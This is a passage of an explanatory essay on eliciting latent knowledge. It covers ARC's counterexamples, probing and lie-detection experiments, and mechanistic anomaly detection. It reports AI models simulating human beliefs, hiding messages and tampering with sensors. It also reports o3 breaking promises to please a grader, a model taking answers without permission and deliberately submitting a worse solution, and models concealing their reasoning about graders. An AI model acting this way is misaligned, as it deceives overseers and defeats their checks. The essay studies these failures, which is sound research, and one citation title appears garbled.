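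The penalty makes this more plausible because it rewards scrambling. Still, training would have to find a scrambled simulator before it found an honest reporter, and the fact that someone could write such a simulator doesn't show that training would produce one.

The counterexample to compression relies on more assumptions. Under this proposal, developers would shrink the predictor's state until it contained enough to answer their questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. In theory, the most efficient way to do this is to simulate what people would believe and store only what is needed to select one of the worlds they consider possible. The most straightforward version would list every possible world. ARC wasn't sure that this method could be made practical, and it expected the best compressor to use something like honest translation in some places and human imitation in others.

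Each family failed ARC's test, but some failed worse than others. A reporter that says what people believe needs only a good model of people. One that hides messages in an elaborate, consistent story also needs a workable code. A developer choosing among imperfect methods would want to know this, although ARC's analysis can't show how likely either failure is.

### What the method is good for

Christiano and colleagues argue that working on paper lets them examine many training strategies in the time it would take to implement and test one. It also lets them study AIs that don't exist yet. They worried that the answers would become urgent soon after experiments became easy.

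A single counterexample can also save a lot of duplicated work. Suppose developers hide extra cameras and microphones in the vault and show their recordings to the people who label the data. In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021), Christiano replies that the reporter could learn to predict all the recordings and say what people would conclude from them. The same can happen with seismographs or any other sensor. Training many reporters and trusting the ones that agree doesn't help either if they have all learned to do this. Someone who knows this can stop looking for a better sensor or a larger group of reporters and think about why training would favour an honest reporter.

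Even if nobody finds a worst-case solution, experimenters can learn from the failures what to look for. For instance, an experimenter who has read about the hidden messages knows to check whether the second AI still benefits when someone rewords the answers.

### Possible failures and likely ones

Christiano wrote of his counterexamples, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible." He added that it would also be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their chances, but that he was not doing so.

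In one of Christiano's examples, an AI has tampered with the vault's sensors, and the owners ask a second AI to do an experiment that reveals it. The second AI could cheat by tampering with the sensors itself. To rule this out, the owners might trust only quick experiments, on the theory that revealing old tampering takes less time than creating new tampering. But Christiano imagines a case in which an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering makes it take *N* steps to reveal. Revealing 200 steps of tampering then takes only 10 steps, while revealing 2,100 steps of tampering takes 200. Tampering with an untouched vault can take little more than 100 steps, so a time limit short enough to rule that out would also rule out revealing the heavier tampering, and the most heavily tampered vault would look the safest.

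This example shows that the test isn't reliable in every case. But its formula is made up, and it gives no evidence that real sensors behave this way. ARC puts the burden of proof on the builder, who must show that a problem can't occur. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to work on next, but a method that fails it could still work nearly every time.

Shlegeris pointed out that training is not designed to produce a dangerous AI, so it matters how common the bad outcomes are. His *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that if an AI is already misaligned after training and is looking for a way past its overseers, blocking some of its options achieves very little, because it can use the rest. A counterexample in which training finds a bad reporter therefore needs evidence about how often that happens, but a counterexample that reveals a gap in the defences against a hostile AI is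 much more serious, because the AI may search for that gap.

Christiano also sets a low bar for the breaker. When Shah asked how he decides that a story about failure is convincing enough to make him look for a new algorithm, he said he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He thought there had always been some story about how amplification might fail, yet he had worked on it for years, so he evidently didn't treat every possible failure as a reason to give up.

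Some critics object that the imagined AIs are too simple, since a real network won't just simulate physics or work through a list of logical deductions. Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do similar things, along with many others, and that a method that fails on simple thinking is unlikely to succeed on complicated thinking. He said he had not seen any method that relied on an AI being complicated.

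By the end of 2021, he and his colleagues had described something close to an exception. They proposed penalising a reporter if it works with many different predictors. A bad reporter can easily get around this penalty only if its own predictor is simple enough to memorise. They thought the penalty had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they said seemed to be the typical case. A complex network could therefore be safer in this respect than a simple one, and a counterexample based on a simple network would be misleading.

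Many machine learning researchers raised a more basic objection with Christiano and colleagues, that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is only loosely connected to the risks. Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns and expected many of the field's questions to turn out to be badly posed. But they thought their game was an exception, because they worked only with ideas they believed they could make precise. If they couldn't make an idea precise, they counted that as a failure and learned from it.

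A counterexample on paper can help show whether an argument holds together, but not whether the imagined AIs resemble the ones people will build. Christiano acknowledges that theorists in ordinary computer science also have a firmer basis for judging what counts as a hard case. To show that an algorithm is slow, they can write down the exact network of points and lines on which it is slow, but nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor found that ELK made philosophical sense but had trouble translating it into experiments on current models.

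Christiano didn't expect theory to be enough. Even if nobody could find a flaw in a method, he thought the best support for it would be some convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to break it. He expected the practical work after that to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter.

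### No known approach

Counterexamples to every known method would not prove that no method can work. ARC's counterexamples don't rule out even the families of methods they defeat, because someone might add a new ingredient or combine two proposals. The 2026 theorems by Friedl and colleagues come closer to an impossibility proof, but they concern feedback on an AI's behaviour and leave other kinds of training open.

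In 2020, Christiano knew of no approach that made theoretical progress on inaccessible information. By December 2021, he and his colleagues thought that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator. They had at first believed that the core of the problem was finding any training objective at all that favors the honest reporter. Now they weren't sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that captured it.

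The counterexamples give developers good reason not to assume that a known method will work on every AI. They are much weaker evidence that the search for a better method is hopeless, and the people who produced most of them were optimistic about finding one.

### The forecasts

In 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He and his co-authors disagreed about the odds, but they jointly wrote that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

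The prize was the first large test of these hopes, and it produced some new tricks and counterexamples but no solution. ARC later changed its programme and now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. Christiano called this approach "kind of crazily ambitious" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. He put the chance of complete success at 10–20% and said that what ARC wanted might be impossible.

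Progress seems to have picked up since then. A researcher who first worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as an intern in 2022 wrote on its blog that 2025 saw the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress they had seen there. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the agenda has changed so much that earlier public descriptions omit much of what is now central. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

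These numbers are estimates of different things, so they don't show a fall from 50% to 10%. The first was the chance that a solution to ELK exists, whether or not anyone finds it. The later ones were the chances that a particular programme succeeds, and the last also has a deadline. A few years without a solution is only weak evidence that none exists.

Christiano's one-year forecast, that major progress was unlikely, is easier to judge, though it's debatable whether ARC's change of direction counts as the kind of progress he had in mind. The optimism he shared with his co-authors looks worse in hindsight, because by 2026 ARC still had neither a worst-case solution nor a demonstration that there can't be one.

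Christiano now expects clearer feedback. He describes ARC's current programme as a specific technical bet that researchers can prove wrong, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance they will find out within 6 to 12 months.

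## Evidence from trained models on whether honesty generalises

Christiano and colleagues described an AI that tells people what they already believe, but could not say how often training would produce one. If training would rarely produce one, as some optimists expect, developers could get honest answers without finding a method that works in the worst case.

### Concepts that people and AIs might share

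One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at much the same concepts. An AI that already had our concept of a diamond would need to learn little else to tell us where the diamond is. The direct translator would then be simple, and training might find it by default.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to some everyday evidence for this. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before they heard the word. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and their success in merging separately trained networks suggests the networks represent things in similar ways.

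Wentworth and Lorell prove when one mind's concept must also be present in another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two things they can both observe, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, such as the molecules in two distant parts of a container of gas. Each agent explains what the two have in common using a latent variable, meaning one that it doesn't observe directly. The first agent's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

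- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X<sub>1</sub> adds no information about X<sub>2</sub>, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>).

The temperature of the gas roughly meets both conditions. If Λ is natural, any variable the second agent uses will determine Λ, as long as that variable also satisfies mediation. The second agent's variable must carry all the information that the two parts of the gas share, which includes the temperature. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, because the second agent could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as its latent variable, so anything certain to be in its model must be recoverable from either one alone.

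The conditions don't have to hold exactly. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The second batch predicts the majority in the first with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

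This is a reason to think ontology mismatch may be less common than the worst case allows, but it is far from showing that honesty is easy. Natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two observations, while people most need to question an AI where it predicts better than they do. And it shows only that a translation exists, not that the translation is short or that training would find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to match words to variables, which is hard.

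The SmartVault illustrates another difficulty. Let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be the feeds from two cameras. While the cameras work, either feed shows whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence meets the redundancy condition. If the AI sometimes fakes both feeds, neither is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. The feeds still share a picture of a diamond, so the guarantee covers the picture but not the diamond's presence.

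The beliefs of evaluators may be just as natural a concept as the truth. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that any capable model has strong reason to represent the process that grades it, and they call the grader a natural abstraction. If so, a human simulator could use a concept the model already has, just as an honest policy could. Shared concepts would make both policies simpler, and it would still be unclear which one training favours.

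### The first experiments

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to look for a model's beliefs without telling it any answers. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, on yes-or-no questions. For each question, the probe sees the activations that go with "yes" and those that go with "no", and it gives each answer a probability of being true. Training minimises

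(p<sub>yes</sub> + p<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + min(p<sub>yes</sub>, p<sub>no</sub>)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probe for putting both near one half. The resulting probes often identified the true answer. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite this as evidence that models often have the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

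However, things other than the truth can also fit. Suppose every question mentions what some fictional character thinks. A probe that gives her answer a probability of 1 and the other answer 0 gets a perfect score of zero, just as a probe for the truth would. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when they added a character's opinion or a random irrelevant word to the text, the method often found that instead of the truth. They could tell because they knew the right answers. On questions that nobody can check, a probe for the truth and a probe for somebody's opinion would look equally good.

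Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They trained probes on the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the performance lost to the errors, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to train the probe. So a fairly simple probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. But the same training also rewarded these models for right answers, which favoured keeping those answers easy to extract. The experimenters also knew the correct answer to every question.

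In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets that come closer to the SmartVault. Each example has several measurements meant to show whether something happened. In some examples, the researchers guarantee that nobody has tampered with the measurements. In others, the measurements all look good, and a detection method has to work out whether the event really happened or the measurements were faked. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but still missed some cases. To succeed, a method must generalise from trusted measurements to faked ones, which is what the owners of the SmartVault need. But people had to write the fakes, so the datasets can't include tampering that people would never have thought of.

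Burns and others at OpenAI tried a different comparison in the same year, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels the data, and a larger model trains on its labels, mistakes included. The researchers then measure

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling were 90%, for instance, the student would have recovered half of the gap.

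The students usually did better than their supervisors. Harris and colleagues suggest that a strong model can correct a weak supervisor when the truth explains the labels more simply than the supervisor's misunderstandings do. As evidence, they cite the finding that students recovered more of the truth after unsupervised training on related material, which may have made the relevant concept more prominent. But the students also copied some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues expect this to persist when the errors are systematic. This fits the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, in which the problem comes from mistakes the AI can predict.

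Burns and colleagues warned that using small models to stand in for human supervisors could give overly optimistic results. A large model may not easily imitate a small model's mistakes, but it has read a great deal of human writing and could be very good at imitating ours. When nobody can produce the correct labels, researchers also can't train a model on them to measure how well it could have done.

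### Training without reliable labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. A pretrained model answers a set of questions, and a program fixes any answers that contradict each other. The program then splits the questions into groups. For each group, it trains the model on all the other groups and has it answer that group again. After several rounds, the model should be able to predict each answer from the others.

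According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind have matched models trained on correct labels. It argues that they succeed because the most coherent set of answers is also the one that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. Searching for coherence therefore works like a preference for simple rules, which are more likely to carry over to new questions.

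This would be very encouraging if the truth were always the most coherent set of answers. But what well-informed people believe is also fairly coherent, and a pretrained model has learned mostly from what people write. Its answers might therefore match the human view in the cases where the AI knows better. Matching the correct labels doesn't rule this out, because people already knew those answers.

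Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy in other ways too. The datasets often contain no feature more prominent than truth, have balanced numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer definitely. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties. No technique they tried performed reliably on any of them, including methods that train on easy questions and test on hard ones. Combining techniques helped only partly.

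Harris and colleagues propose to keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed that feedback is. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example comes with a description of the evaluator. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any described in training and hope the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The rewards depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, given by a number *s*:

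| The user's answer is | The model says it is right | The model says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned more reward than correcting it. The researchers then told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was zero. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. But the results varied a lot between training runs. Six of the nine learned to respond strongly to the description, and three remained about as likely to agree as before.

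In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. This raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the original model had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles, so the labels reversed only part of the drop.

The idea suits the problem of inaccessible knowledge well, because an AI that simulated an evaluator who knew everything would give honest answers. But the experiments don't test whether a model can simulate such an evaluator. When *s* was below 1, the model received more reward for correcting a wrong sum, and someone had to know the right sum to give that reward. Developers would have to hope that a model which has learned how careful people differ from careless ones can extend the pattern to someone who sees what no person can. The model might instead simulate a very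 careful person, who would still lack the inaccessible knowledge.

### Knowledge that training has suppressed

Developers in China train their language models to censor political topics, which gives researchers an unintended test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models. Their answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, are often false but sometimes correct, so the models evidently contain more knowledge than their answers usually reveal. The researchers generated 960 questions, kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, and used 90 of them for the test. They took more than 1,500 correct facts from an uncensored model.

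Several simple methods made the answers more truthful, though none got rid of all the falsehoods. The most reliable were leaving out the formatting that marks a text as a chat, showing the model examples of its own truthful answers, and training it in general honesty on topics unrelated to the censored ones. One effective prompt was a document that quoted a censored "Chinese AI" and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose answer the model then wrote. The censored models were also nearly as good as an uncensored model at judging whether their own responses were false.

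General honesty training worked on topics it didn't cover, which is encouraging. But the hidden facts are public knowledge that the models learned from things people wrote. A model can write what an unbiased source would say about Tiananmen Square without having to put into words anything people don't already know. If no source has ever answered a question, the same prompt may produce only what an unbiased writer would believe.

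Another approach is to use a second model to interpret the first one's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, simple classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after a passage. They then tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets.

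The oracle correctly named the secret word 21% of the time on a set of 20 models that each gave hints about such a word without stating it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from any model trained to keep a secret, so it had generalised well beyond its training.

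*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that the oracles still invent details and give answers too vague to prove false. They can also succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. This last failure closely resembles human simulation, because the oracle would say what any reader of the text could have inferred without looking inside the model.

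To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles to predict what a model was going to write next, using questions that couldn't be answered from the text so far. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. In one version of the secret-word task, they also asked each question ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Repeating questions is an easy way to remove details the oracle invents at random, but it can't remove mistakes the oracle makes every time.

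The experimenters knew all of these secrets, and an oracle learns to put activations into words from questions whose answers someone already knows. It might also do this for knowledge that no human has, but it could again learn to simulate a human's answers instead of translating the activations.

### Confessions and lie detectors

Developers have also tried training models to report their own misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a separate confession after its main answer. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. In another project, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

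That second result is some of the best evidence that honesty can spread from easy questions to harder ones, because admitting to a hidden goal is very different from admitting to a wrong answer. But researchers who reward confessions have to know whether the model misbehaved, and they could confirm that models revealed their hidden objectives because someone had planted those objectives.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested how well lie detectors work when a model isn't trying to confess. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. They first told 31 models to lie about trivia, and all their detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained models to lie about hidden behaviour. One of these, a new version of the model that denies knowing its user's gender, still used feminine forms when translating the user's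 words into French.

Each figure below is the average of the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | What it looks at | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model says whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
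| Unrelated questions | Answers to 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But it had an advantage, because the researchers kept only the lies where the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

To show that a lie detector missed a lie, someone first has to establish that the model believed something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Experiments can therefore include only lies that somebody can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could still contribute to a broader audit but are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

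A lie and an honest answer can even use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied replies in which models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One model replied only "I do not know the answer" 190 times, and 78 of these replies were lies, since the model had shown that it did know. Detectors built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters did no better than random ones on these replies, because they mostly responded to wording.

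The researchers then built a detector from the difference between knowing and not knowing. They placed the same denial after 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. The detector separated the lies from the honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. They also compared six detectors at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Each caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

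Probes that do work may not be detecting truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found signals of truthfulness that carried over between tasks needing similar skills but not to tasks in general. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, so an error that draws on real knowledge can look much like a correct answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes that read the model's own activations did no better than probes that read a different model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Whatever the reason, a probe could score well on such tests without detecting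 knowledge specific to that model.

### Models that aim at the score

The encouraging experiments mostly test whether a model represents the truth internally. Recent evidence is less encouraging on the separate question of whether the model has learned to aim for the truth or for a good score.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever the grader rewards. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped.

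They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also sided more strongly with the grader on questions of coding style, while the model's choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less over training.

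This looks much like the policy Christiano described in 2020, which works out what the trainer will reward and produces it. The researchers also tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority. One exception was a model trained to please users, which still tended to favour the grader on three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues collect similar signs from other companies' models. Anthropic reported that one of its models obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". During training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders without this reasoning appearing in its written output, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward.

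Safety training might remove this tendency, but it's hard to tell. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared a late version of o3 from before safety training with the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, safety training cut the falsification rate from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Even where this reasoning nearly disappeared, the researchers could not say whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

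This evidence has limits. The researchers say that reasoning about graders is not harmful in itself, and they found that successful cheating stayed very rare throughout the part of training they studied. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether their published transcripts show such reasoning at all. The 87% figure also comes from a model without safety training that had just read thousands of documents about what graders want. Still, reinforcement learning seems to have moved o3 towards serving the grader, and a company that uses the same kind of training to get honest answers can't assume that it will have the opposite effect.

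### Telling a translator from a simulator

Most of these experiments imitate the hard case by hiding answers that the experimenters have. A better test would use facts that nobody could check during training but that people can check later. For example, developers could ask an AI to predict the results of experiments that laboratories haven't run yet, then focus on the cases where experts turn out to be wrong. If the model had planned its own work around the true result but told people what the experts expected, it would probably be simulating the experts. This test still wouldn't directly show whether a model is honest about facts that people can never check.

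Developers could adapt the method used on o3 to test whether an AI is a direct translator or a human simulator, even if they don't know the correct answers to their questions. Suppose the SmartVault's footage sometimes has a faint flicker. Developers could train one copy of the AI on documents in which the vault's inspectors take the flicker as proof that the diamond is gone, and another on documents in which they ignore it. They would then show both copies the same flickering footage and ask whether the diamond is in the room. A human simulator's answer would depend on what the inspectors believe, while a direct translator's would not, so the developers would only have to compare the two copies' answers.

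An honest AI might also change its answer if it took the inspectors' opinion as evidence about flickers. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem when their documents described only one authority's preferences and models assumed that other authorities would agree. They solved it by having two authorities disagree. Here, the documents could add that the inspectors' views about the flicker have no basis in fact. The AI might also behave well because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this when the prompt stated what the grader wanted, which is partly why they changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

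If the answers differed, developers would have good evidence of a simulator. Matching answers would not settle whether the AI was honest, because it might be simulating someone who knows more than the inspectors and would also ignore the flicker.

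## Explaining a network instead of questioning it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to use the difference between how a direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers. Its researchers want to work out a network's behaviour from its internal calculations, so that they can tell without questioning it when it behaves well for the wrong reason. ARC still describes this work as the most promising approach to the agenda it set out in the 2021 report.

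### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection links the 2021 report to the current work. It means flagging an output that a network produced for a different reason than in training. Suppose the SmartVault's owners watched it for a year, and nobody touched the camera. The camera showed a diamond because light bounced off the diamond and into the lens. Then the AI proposes a plan that would make the camera show a diamond by having a machine feed it a recording. The picture would be the same, but an explanation of the past year's pictures wouldn't cover the recording, and the owners could reject the plan for that reason alone. They wouldn't have to find the AI's concept of a diamond, as they would with a probe, or train anything to put its knowledge into words.

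An unusual reason isn't always a bad one, though. If the owners installed new lamps, the camera would show the diamond for a slightly different reason, and a detector that raised the alarm at every such change would be useless. The training examples also have to be free of tampering. If the AI had been faking the picture with a recording all year, the detector would treat the recording as normal.

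*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) briefly sketches how developers might use such a detector. They would first build a system that recognises catastrophic actions well enough that the AI could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then explain why this system normally stays silent, and train the AI to avoid both setting it off and keeping it silent for an unusual reason.

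### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. One might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, written in a mathematical language for another program to use. ARC calls them heuristic explanations, after the heuristic arguments that mathematicians find convincing without a proof. For example, a simple argument for infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) is to treat the primes as if they were scattered at random and calculate how many pairs this would produce.

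Arguments of this kind assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a circuit has three inputs, each on half the time. The circuit is on when *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are both on and *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are both on. Each pair is on a quarter of the time, so if the pairs were unrelated, the circuit would be on 1/16 of the time. It is actually on 1/8 of the time, because both pairs include *x*<sub>2</sub>. An explanation of the circuit has to mention this shared input.

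ARC's researchers believe that whenever a simple estimate like 1/16 is wrong by more than chance would explain, there is a reason that someone could state about as briefly as the surprising fact. They call this the no-coincidence principle.

### Calculating an average from the weights

Until 2025, ARC had no clear standard for deciding whether an explanation was good enough. It now asks whether the explanation helps predict a network's average output at least as well as running the network many times.

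Take a single artificial neuron with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub> and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. One way to find the average output is to try 100 random inputs, which typically gives an answer that is off by about 0.3. But the average also follows from the weights, 3 and 4. The sum has a bell curve too, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average of its positive part is

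5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

It would take about 85,000 random inputs to get an answer that is typically within 0.01 of this.

The difference is greater for rare events. Suppose something terrible happens whenever the neuron's output is above 25, which is five standard deviations above the mean. The chance of this is about 1 in 3.5 million. Someone who tried 10,000 inputs would almost certainly see nothing go wrong and might conclude there was no risk. The calculation gives the right figure even if the event has never happened.

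Neyman and colleagues give an example closer to what they want to do with AI. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only when three unrelated conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>, and observing one would take around 10<sup>18</sup> trials. But someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate how often each one holds, using about three million trials in total, and multiply the results. (If the conditions tended to occur together, multiplying them would give far too low a figure, so the explanation has to be right about whether they are related.)

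### The matching sampling principle

Neyman and colleagues turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Running a network on *N* random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the outputs ÷ *N*.

According to the principle, for any type of network there is a method that works by reasoning from the network's internals, takes about as long as *N* runs, and has a squared error no larger than this. The method may use advice about the network's structure if the advice isn't much longer than the network's description.

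An obvious way to cheat is to write the average output into the advice. Neyman and colleagues prevent this by requiring the same advice to work for a large family of questions about the network, since the answer to one question won't help with the others. They average the error over questions picked at random.

A second version of the principle requires a program that finds the advice by tracking the network during training and building up the advice as it goes, using computing in proportion to what training uses. If the program needed as much computing as training, developers would need twice as much in total to produce a network they could analyse. Neyman and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

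They have no formal definition of reasoning from the internals, which they call "mechanistic" estimation. Their working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and so 1,048,576 possible cases, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 cases and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method without further advice would put it at 100 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the 100 results give it no grounds to change the estimate of 0 for the other cases.

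This estimate is terrible if the network always outputs 1, but ARC expects there to be a short explanation in that case, which the advice could include. The rule is strict because a deceptive AI might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. An estimate based on the assumption that the tests are representative would be wrong about such an AI.

### What ARC can do so far

By late 2025, ARC's researchers could match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) reported results for MLPs with random weights. MLPs are simple neural networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

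The calculation for one neuron doesn't carry over directly to a whole network. After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve, and neurons that share inputs are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues therefore track summary statistics called cumulants. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. The method starts from the inputs and estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, until it reaches the average output. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

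For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the method started to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed number of layers, their best method beats sampling if the network is wide enough. The proof covers a somewhat different type of neuron than most of their experiments used.

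They tested rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. It beat the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

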